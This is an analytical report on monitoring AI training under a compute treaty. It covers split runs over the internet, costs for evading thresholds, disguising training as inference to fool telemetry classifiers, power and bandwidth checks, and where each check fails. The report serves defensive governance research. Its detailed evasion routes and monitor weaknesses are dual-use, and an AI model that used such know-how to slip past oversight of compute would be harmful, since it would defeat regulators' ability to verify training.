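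| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 at a time, with 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 over the run, mostly consumer chips |
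| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48, with one A100 each |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) matters most here because it used the most compute. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. In each round, a node trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so it was computing 94.5% of the time. The node sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit label for its position. This was 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits.

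The nodes' link speeds, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, do not seem to fit these numbers. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each node has to download updates from up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Seventy seconds would be about right for 500 mega*bytes* per second. If the nodes had links that fast, the run still shows that training can do without a data center's network, but it is weaker evidence that home connections would be enough.

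The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but it did better than the model on some other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, described the model as one people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Nobody appears to have completed a run with more compute over the public internet since Covenant-72B. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the Orion-100B run the largest of its kind, which is true of the number of parameters. But his company stopped it after two days to save money, and it used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far bigger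 model on the network that had produced Covenant-72B. In August, that network produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, with 10 billion parameters. Its makers held a competition in which participants took turns improving the best version so far, rather than training it in one joint run.

The later runs add evidence about node numbers. Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and it reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster.

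In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs, but that their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. It thought larger runs were technically feasible, but that volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips this decade. A shortage of chips may not hold back a state or a rich company, which could buy them.

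### What a hidden run would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what such an evader could achieve. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Scher and colleagues do, tests their draft treaty against an evader who keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents. The nodes have ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections, and the run may last two years.

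His simulator starts with the raw number of operations that the chips perform for training, C_throughput, and discounts it twice:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the compute that a single well-connected cluster would need to do the same training. The efficiency η is a product of up to four penalties:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** is the penalty for waiting H steps between exchanges. Rahman sets it at 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the compute.
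- **η_comp** is the penalty for compressing the updates. Rahman puts it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, on the evidence of Covenant-72B.
- **η_rep** is the penalty for replicas drifting apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and does the most damage in most of his scenarios.
- **η_act** is the penalty for compressing activations, and applies only if several nodes share one copy of the model.

The second discount, χ, reflects the limited memory of each node. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and the amount of training text, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model. An evader whose nodes can hold only a fairly small model trains it on far more text than is optimal, so a cluster with more memory could get the same quality from less compute.

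In the 10^25 FLOP scenario, for example, 34 nodes perform about 2.7 × 10^25 raw operations. They exchange updates every 19 steps, so the penalties for waiting and compression combine to a factor of about 0.93. Drift among the 34 replicas multiplies this by about 0.4, which brings η to 0.37 and C_local to 10^25. The model has 160 billion parameters and is trained on seven times the optimal amount of text, so χ is 0.63 and the final model is as good as one from a centralized run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

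These are the cheapest set-ups that Rahman found for four targets. The costs cover hardware only.

| Target (C_local) | Nodes | Chips | η | Text, relative to the optimum | C_quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | 0.80 | 1.3 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | 0.37 | 7 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 0.15 | 26 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
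| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 0.39 | 51 times | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first row is the most troubling for the draft treaty, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Two nodes, which together cost less than many houses in San Francisco, would be enough to exceed that limit with almost no loss of quality.

At the high end of the table, the evader gets much less for the money. The 10^26 run is worth only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP after the quality adjustment, roughly the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The fourth row costs more than eight times as much as the third, but its C_quality is less than twice as high. Rahman's own figures do not support his conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies about 5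 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a model from 2025. Rahman does point out that the adjustment is too harsh on mild overtraining, which developers choose deliberately because smaller models are cheaper to run, but training on 51 times the optimal amount of text is well beyond mild.

Legal thresholds, however, apply to raw operations, even those the evader uses inefficiently. The 34-node network would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about nine months.

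### How far to trust the estimate

The low prices depend on very long runs. The node counts in the first three rows work out only if the chips run for about 740 days at 40% utilization. Rahman takes that limit from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer does better to start later with better hardware and software. Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% under a restrictive treaty, for which the formula gives 740 days. At today's rates, it gives four and a half months.

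So the prices for passing the European and Californian thresholds apply only if a treaty has already slowed AI progress. To finish in four and a half months, an evader would need more than five times as many chips, and more again to make up for the extra drift. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the cheapest set-ups in the table would fall short in that time. In any case, neither law requires anyone to register chips, so a company that wanted to break either law today would have little reason to split its run.

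The 10^26 estimate is the least reliable. At the utilization of the smaller set-ups, 75,296 H100s could perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, but the figures in the table imply only 2.5 × 10^26, about a fifteenth as many. This is probably because pairs of nodes in this scenario share each copy of the model and exchange updates every three steps, so they spend most of their time waiting for a slow connection. Faster links or better compression of activations could greatly reduce the cost. Orion-100B ran at about 65% of data-center speed during its training phases with the model split over 16 nodes, though its connections ran at roughly a gigabit per second.

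Limited training data, however, would make an evader's model worse than the table suggests. By the formula 6ND, 2.5 × 10^26 raw operations on a model with 180 billion parameters correspond to about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Rahman mentions a need for tens of trillions and acknowledges that even this is more than developers have so far collected from the open web. An evader would therefore have to reuse text many times.

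Rahman's estimates also depend on extrapolation. He fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to as many as 250 times more replicas and models up to 300 times larger. Covenant-72B, the largest run he could check against, used about a twentieth of the compute in the 10^25 scenario and a two-hundredth of the compute in the 10^26 scenario. He considers his assumptions cautious on the whole, and a comparison with Epoch AI supports him. Epoch AI notes that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and naively extends this to a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes. The same rule gives a twofold loss at 34 nodes, which is smaller than the 2.7-fold loss implied by Rahman's η of 0.37.

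Experiments published since then have had mixed results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 replicas on small models, and every low-communication method lost quality as replicas were added. A better way of merging the updates recovered part of the loss, and helped most with the largest numbers of replicas. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes the same decline when more replicas share a fixed amount of text, and lists several newer methods that reduce it.

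One result contradicts Rahman's assumption that the penalty for waiting longer between exchanges shrinks as models grow. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that increasing the interval from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. This may not matter much for the scenarios in the table, because their nodes never go more than 19 steps without an exchange.

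None of this undermines the finding for the smallest runs in the range. A run of 10^24 FLOP on two nodes needs about three times the compute of Covenant-72B, with fewer replicas and an only slightly larger model. The resources needed for a split run that could compete with the best models remain uncertain, and the estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

### Linking a few huge sites is a different matter

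Large companies also study training across several sites, because 10 gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI examined a run that would draw that much from several sites and reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Rahman describes a plan to link 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The average site would draw more than 400 megawatts. A monitor could hardly overlook any of them, and the cables would be further evidence that they belonged together. However, the methods overlap with those an evader would use, so large companies' progress in linking their own sites may also help evaders.

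### Catching a split run

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against two kinds of evader and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-states | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
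| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections (at short notice) | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

No measure gets a high rating against a state, the kind of evader that worried test-ban negotiators. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, not backed by probability estimates. Each rating is for a single measure, and Rahman expects a combination to do better.

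Bandwidth caps would work if a government could enforce them. In the simulator, the hardware for a 10^25 run costs $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. But the government would have to slow everyone's internet to a small fraction of its current speed, and an evader who has put hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips in a building will find a way to buy a faster connection. The draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second between machines is 250 times the speed that Rahman's evader needs.

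Monitoring network traffic is no more promising. Nearly all of it is encrypted, so a monitor can see only how much data travels and where. A node in a 10^25 FLOP run can operate on less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of a US household, and the evader has some freedom to vary the timing and route of the traffic. Rahman judges that a node's heat and power use would not reveal it either, since 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts.

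The memory threshold is the only countermeasure designed specifically for this scheme. To train a model, a node has to store the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which in Rahman's scenarios takes 14 to 16 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory and can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters. Fifty A100s, an older chip, have almost the same computing power but 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 250 billion parameters. Since the draft treaty measured only computing power, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory to avoid much of the overtraining penalty.

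MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore amended the draft in April to also require registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. To stay under this limit, an evader must either train a smaller model or divide the model among nodes, and both waste compute. MIRI estimated that a hidden frontier-scale run would then need five times as many nodes and cost nearly twice as much. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also gives about five times as many nodes for a model of equal quality, but a cost increase of roughly 50% for a 10^25 run.

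MIRI's claim that the amendment closes the loophole is too strong. The cheapest set-ups at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use nodes of 16 H100s. Each node has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new rule leaves these set-ups and their costs unchanged. The rule helps in the middle of the range, where it makes the evader run more sites.

Hardware trends also help the monitor, at least if the threshold stays fixed. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet to date, used a server with eight B200 chips. Such a server has about 18 H100-equivalents of computing power and more than 1,500 gigabytes of memory, and either figure is enough to require registration under the draft treaty. To avoid registration, the participants would have had to split up their servers or use older ones.

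Besides the measures in the table, Rahman relies on ordinary financial investigation. A private company that buys hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves a record of invoices and bank transfers, and investigators who look for payments split up to avoid reporting rules already know how to connect small transactions. States can hide purchases more easily. Inspectors who reach one node may find evidence that leads to others, but newer training methods tolerate the loss of a node, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time.

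### How splitting compares with decoupling

Both schemes weaken the signal but are less efficient. The nuclear tester has to pay for excavation, while an AI developer who splits a 10^25 FLOP training run across 34 nodes pays about three times as much for hardware as for a centralized run and gets a somewhat worse model.

Rock limits how much decoupling is possible, and the highest measured factor is still the figure of about 72 from 1966. No such limit is known for low-communication training, and the methods are improving quickly. Rahman's simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression of updates. He raised this to 150-fold after a single run, Covenant-72B, showed that it worked. A monitoring threshold based on one year's methods may be too loose the next year.

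Low-communication training is also much easier to practice than decoupling, because a state would risk exposure with every decoupled test, while developers of low-communication training experiment openly and publish their results. Cruz reports about 750 trial runs before Orion-100B. Even under the draft treaty, an evader could legally practice on small models.

Splitting a run across more sites gives the monitor more chances to detect it. A decoupled nuclear test takes one cavity and one team, but a split run needs buildings, power, connections and maintenance at every node for as long as it lasts, and each of the people involved might talk. If every node independently had a 99% chance of going unnoticed for the whole run, the chance of all of them going unnoticed would be 98% with two nodes, 71% with 34 and 0.2% with 625. The real chances are unknown, and nodes under the same management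 are unlikely to be independent, but splitting a run clearly makes it more likely that at least one node will be found, even though each is better hidden.

Finding one node is also weaker evidence of a violation than finding a test site. A radioactive cavity is evidence of a nuclear explosion, but a room with 16 chips is legal, and its owner can deny any link to other rooms. For the smallest runs, inspectors also gain almost no advantage from the number of sites. An evader who only wants to pass 10^24 FLOP needs two rooms and 32 chips, which are much easier to hide than a cavity the size of an apartment block a kilometer underground.

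## Passing training off as other work on rented or declared chips

An evader can train on chips the monitor already knows about and claim the chips are doing other work. This is like hiding a nuclear test in a mine blast, but with much more cover, because large data centers run inference and other lawful work day and night.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud customer who rents chips and controls only the programs that run on them. The provider controls the machines and can measure what they do, so the customer has to make training look like other work in those measurements. The second is an operator who owns the machines, controls all their software, and wants to deceive a regulator or a foreign inspector. This operator may be able to fake the measurements.

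### Structuring across accounts and providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of structuring by cloud customers. A customer can run a series of jobs under different accounts or with different providers, each continuing from the partly trained model left by the previous job. It can run jobs in parallel that exchange updates, as in the split runs described above. Or it can disguise a job as inference or a scientific simulation. Seferis and Fist consider the series the easiest and cheapest, because the training stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

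If the customer uses several providers, none of them sees the whole run, so the remedy is to pool their records. Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of frontier models.
- Providers record which chips each job uses, for how long, and how much data and energy it takes. They already collect most of this for billing and maintenance.
- Providers verify their customers' identities.
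- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. If structuring safely would take three years or more, the monitor has succeeded, because the field will have moved on.

The fourth assumption is the least likely to hold. Providers do little of this reporting today, and a worldwide system would require the United States, the European Union and China to agree on it.

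In the first of the method's two steps, the provider compares three properties of each job with thresholds: its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. If the law requires reports above 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, because one run may be split into many jobs. They would set the threshold for operations per second so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, that is about 10^18 operations per second, or 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization.

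In the second step, the monitor adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a total exceeds the legal threshold or the speed threshold, the customer is due for an inspection.

The best argument for this method is that a customer disguising a training job can add fake traffic or run extra programs, but cannot remove the computation that training requires. However, large inference jobs also exceed the thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept this because only a few companies run jobs of that size, and a false alarm leads only to an inspection.

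Low-communication training is a bigger problem. Seferis and Fist say their method fails only if parallel jobs can train together while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely because even after a thousandfold reduction, a frontier run would still produce a lot of traffic at regular intervals, and because the experiments they cite used only four servers. Covenant-72B's training has since cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400, by exchanging data only once every 30 steps and compressing each exchange 146-fold.

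Its nodes still exchanged gigabytes in every round, which a provider could notice, but the method might never examine that traffic. A server with eight H100s running at full speed for 18 months performs about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. That total is below the threshold for a single job, the server's speed is far below the limit, and the server has no fast link to another one. The first step would therefore label its work as non-training, and the second step would leave it out because that step adds up only suspicious jobs. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that many small jobs would be harder to detect. Lower thresholds would help, but they would put many more ordinary customers under suspicion.

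The second step also works customer by customer, so an evader with several front companies can defeat it unless the identity checks reveal who owns them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists splitting work across accounts and adding noise to it among the reasons reliable workload classification remained unsolved.

### How training differs from inference

Workload classification means inferring from a chip's measurable behavior whether it is training, doing inference or doing something else. Inference consists only of the prediction step, known as the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out the corrections, and an update, which applies them. The extra steps affect several things that a monitor can measure:

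- **Energy.** Because of the backward pass, training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference.
- **Memory.** Training takes 14 to 16 bytes per parameter in the split-run scenarios described earlier. Inference with 16-bit numbers takes two, plus working memory for the requests in progress.
- **Traffic between chips.** The pooling of gradients produces patterns that differ from those of inference.
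- **Rhythm.** A large training run alternates between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging data, which draws less. The cycle often takes about a second. Inference servers constantly add and remove users' requests, so their power use has no such steady beat.

A monitor who can measure a site's energy use but not count its tokens cannot tell whether the site trained on a million tokens or served three million to customers, because both use about the same energy.

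A classifier also has to follow a chip's signals over time, because a single snapshot of other work can look like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved from memory. In 35% of them, the ratio was in the range typical of training.

Because reinforcement learning is partly inference, a classifier could misidentify it even if nobody disguises it. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training workloads.

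### Five rounds of monitor against evader

Classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model in early tests that did not involve anyone trying to cheat. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which cites these results, warns that this accuracy may not hold for frontier workloads in real data centers.

Rahman and Tajdari added an adversary who disguises training. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised; 352 were inference; and the other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Once a second, they read nine counters from Nvidia's management software, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. This telemetry reveals nothing about the content of the AI model or its training data, and collecting it does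 not measurably slow the chip.

Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, such as whether power use rises and falls regularly. From 30 seconds of readings, the forest gives a probability that the chip is training. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs not used to train it.

That figure includes kinds of disguise that the classifier had been trained on. To test how well it worked on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari played five rounds in which the evader invented disguises and the monitor then retrained the classifier. For the last column of this table, they retrained it on all the disguises except the one being tested.

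| Round | Type of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unusual patterns of chip use | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use; imitation of non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
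| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. The researchers had those examples because they acted as both evader and monitor. A real monitor who misses a new disguise gets no example of it, so the last column is a better guide to practice.

The tests on several chips are the most relevant to large training runs. The classifier also performed best in these tests, because traffic between chips gives it more information. But the largest test used eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. The multi-chip disguises also date from round 4, before the evader could study the classifier, so nobody has tested the most capable evader on several chips.

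The 43% comes from a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of an existing model, mixed with a lot of inference. Disguised training of a whole model was detected 87% of the time on average. The 87% figure matters more for a limit on large training runs, although the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict large-scale further training of existing models.

A more serious gap is that Rahman and Tajdari, as they note, did not test lawful work on inference servers that handle many users at once, the cover an evader would most plausibly use. The false-alarm rate in a commercial data center could therefore be quite different.

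### When the evader knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari call round 5 a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That is a fair description of a domestic regulator monitoring a company, but rival states would normally both know the classifier before their agreement took effect, because neither would let the other accuse it based on software it could not examine. They should therefore plan on detection rates of 43 to 87% for a new disguise, rather than 98%.

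The states can share the classifier and still keep the sampling secret. If the monitor chooses at random which chips to measure and when, the evader has to keep up the disguise on every chip for the whole run. Random sampling defeats tricks that depend on knowing when a measurement will happen, but it does not defeat a disguise that works all the time.

Disguises also slow training, by 28 to 69% for the four kinds that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. That might be enough to make a company give up, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept the delay.

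A monitor can also add measurements that the disguise was not designed to fool. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket as well as on the chip in 49 of their tests. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, so the wall reading exceeded the chip reading by 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### Readings that the operator cannot forge

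All the telemetry results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can take them itself, but an operator who controls the software can invent them, or record the readings of a lawful job and replay them while training. Better classifiers cannot solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for trustworthy telemetry:

1. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with.
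2. The hardware must sign the readings, and the signature must prevent the operator from sending old ones again.
3. The chip must verify at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring program, for example with one that labels everything as inference.

Current chips do not meet these requirements. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. They therefore looked for evidence that would be useful even if neither the computer nor the chip could be trusted.

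One proposed check is to give the chip computational puzzles and time its answers, since a chip that is busy with other work takes longer. In the most practical version, the monitor fills much of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs those data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model must fetch them over a slower connection. In tests on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds.

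This could help confirm that a chip declared idle is idle. It is much less suitable for a chip with declared work, because the random data take up memory that the work needs. The delay also shows only that something else is using the chip, which might be lawful inference. Monfared and colleagues leave measuring the rates of false alarms and missed violations to future work, and they do not claim to prove that a chip ran a particular program. Their design also allows another chip of the same model to answer, so an operator could have a spare chip answer in place of a busy one.

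The monitor can instead measure from outside with its own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly moves data and its power use dips.

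They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The detection rate was at least 99% for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88% for the fourth, which was again light fine-tuning mixed with inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that rate to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might still evade detection. The probe also has to be next to the chip, and a large site has tens of thousands of chips.

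Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training with a single meter on a whole facility's power supply. Their method searches for the regular pattern that training steps produce in power use, and can follow it if its frequency drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of lawful five-minute windows. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than a quarter of training windows. The strongest version hid 73%, but in a small experiment it required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

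These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers have not checked their own simulation of inference against real measurements. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the beat. Kimpson and colleagues answer that the monitor could place a meter on the storage unit or between it and the chips.

### How many alarms would be real

A classifier with 98% accuracy may still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if violations are rare. Suppose that one workload in 1,000 is illicit. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects 98.9% of training (its recall) and raises a false alarm for 3.06% of other work. The share of alarms that are real is

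P = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of workloads that are illicit. Among 100,000 workloads, 100 are illicit and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the 99,900 lawful ones, or about 3,057. Only about 3% of the alarms are real.

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, more than 97% of the alarms were correct, but most of the runs they tested were training runs. The rate of one in 1,000 is an example, and real monitors would not know the true rate.

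The classifier is still useful at 3%, because it reduces 100,000 workloads to about 3,200 that need a closer look, including nearly all the illicit ones. A monitor can also require a higher probability before raising an alarm, which leads to fewer false accusations but more missed violations.

Repeated readings could help much more. If the errors in successive readings were independent, requiring several alarms in a row would have this effect:

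| Alarms required in a row | Illicit workloads flagged (of 100) | Lawful workloads flagged (of 99,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 2 | 98 | 94 | 51% |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 97% |

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A lawful job that looks like training in one half-minute will probably look like training in the next. In the extreme case, the same 3,057 jobs trigger an alarm every time, and the share stays at 3% no matter how often the monitor checks.

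Kimpson and colleagues accounted for this on the evader's side by simulating runs that kept the same rhythm and background for a whole day. They combined the evidence from successive five-minute windows and raised an alarm when it became strong enough. Against the most effective disguise, this method caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all the rest would have escaped however long the monitor watched, because their windows looked almost the same as lawful ones.

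The target for false alarms was 0.1% of lawful runs, and the simulation produced three in 2,000 lawful runs, or 0.15%. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were illicit, between 37% and 47% of alarms would be real, even if every evader used the best known disguise. The false alarm rate could be higher in a real data center, because some lawful work also has a regular rhythm, such as large batches of offline inference, which would set off the alarm day after day.

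The classifiers also cannot distinguish a permitted small training run from a banned large one. A site that is allowed to fine-tune small models will therefore trigger alarms that correctly detect training but do not reveal a violation.

### Lessons from mines, and the missing 10% rule

Records of routine work can help calibrate the monitor in data centers, as they can in mines. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using a site's own power records from periods without training to set the alarm threshold, and keeping a list of harmless signals from its equipment. But someone has to establish that no training took place in those periods. If the operator was already cheating, the threshold would be set with training counted as normal. An operator who knew the list could also try to make training look like one of the harmless signals.

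Data centers have no counterpart to the 10% rule for mine blasts. The nearest equivalent is a calculation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), who asked how much extra computing an operator could do without exceeding the energy that its declared work might plausibly use. The limit is

H = [(r_high − r_low) × W + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here H is the number of hidden operations and W is the number of declared ones. The values r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else.

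The gap between r_high and r_low is large because an operation's energy use depends partly on the numbers involved. On Nvidia's A100 chip, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and hidden operations took as little as 0.51. An operator who declares operations at the high end of the 16-bit range but runs ones at the low end saves enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared one. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

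With both limits, the worst case is hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the worst case is 0.66 times capacity. These figures are theoretical maximums, but in a test the researchers hid 8-bit work equal to 0.41 times capacity, and the chip used no more energy than in a run with no hidden work.

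Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the ceiling to 0.059 only if the monitor reran the declared work on its own hardware and knew how fast the operator's chips were running, which no monitor can yet verify. The hidden work would also have to be energy-intensive. All the measurements come from single chips of one model, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole facility.

Even a reliable limit of 5.9% would protect less against evasion at data centers than the 10% rule does at mines. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share equals the full capacity of 5,900 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in about two days. An evader has to hide a nuclear device under a single blast and cannot hide a kiloton by adding up small shares of many blasts, whereas a training run can use a small share of a data center's capacity for months.

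Power readings alone are therefore a weak check on a large declared site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes network taps and random checks of records that the operator has committed to in advance.

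## Checking declared data centers by bandwidth limits, traffic taps and recomputation

To check what a declared data center is doing, a monitor needs equipment inside the building, which the operator must allow, whereas seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another country. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an arms-control precedent for such access. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked a plant in Utah. A monitor can similarly watch the cables that carry data in and out of each group of chips, either by limiting how much data passes through them or by recording the data and checking a sample.

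### Limiting the bandwidth

Unlike copies of a model that train together, copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth each use needs for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A node that exchanged full updates every ten seconds would send and receive more than 250 gigabytes per second in total. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model to customers needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, because text takes up little space. A bandwidth limit between these two figures would let the text through but nearly halt ordinary training.

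Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype in a project supervised by Scher of MIRI. They ran different kinds of work on two nodes with two A100 chips each and measured the traffic between the nodes. Text inference produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Ordinary training of two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Low-communication training, with one exchange every 500 steps, cut the total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which would set off an alarm at their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds that limit, so a monitor would have to allow an exception, for example by letting the operator load permitted models from a server that the monitor has checked.

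A real evader would be harder to stop. The prototype's monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could trivially fake its readings. Their imitation evader also did not compress its updates. With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for the 8-billion-parameter model in the test would shrink to about 220 megabytes and could pass through a 1-megabyte-per-second link in under four minutes.

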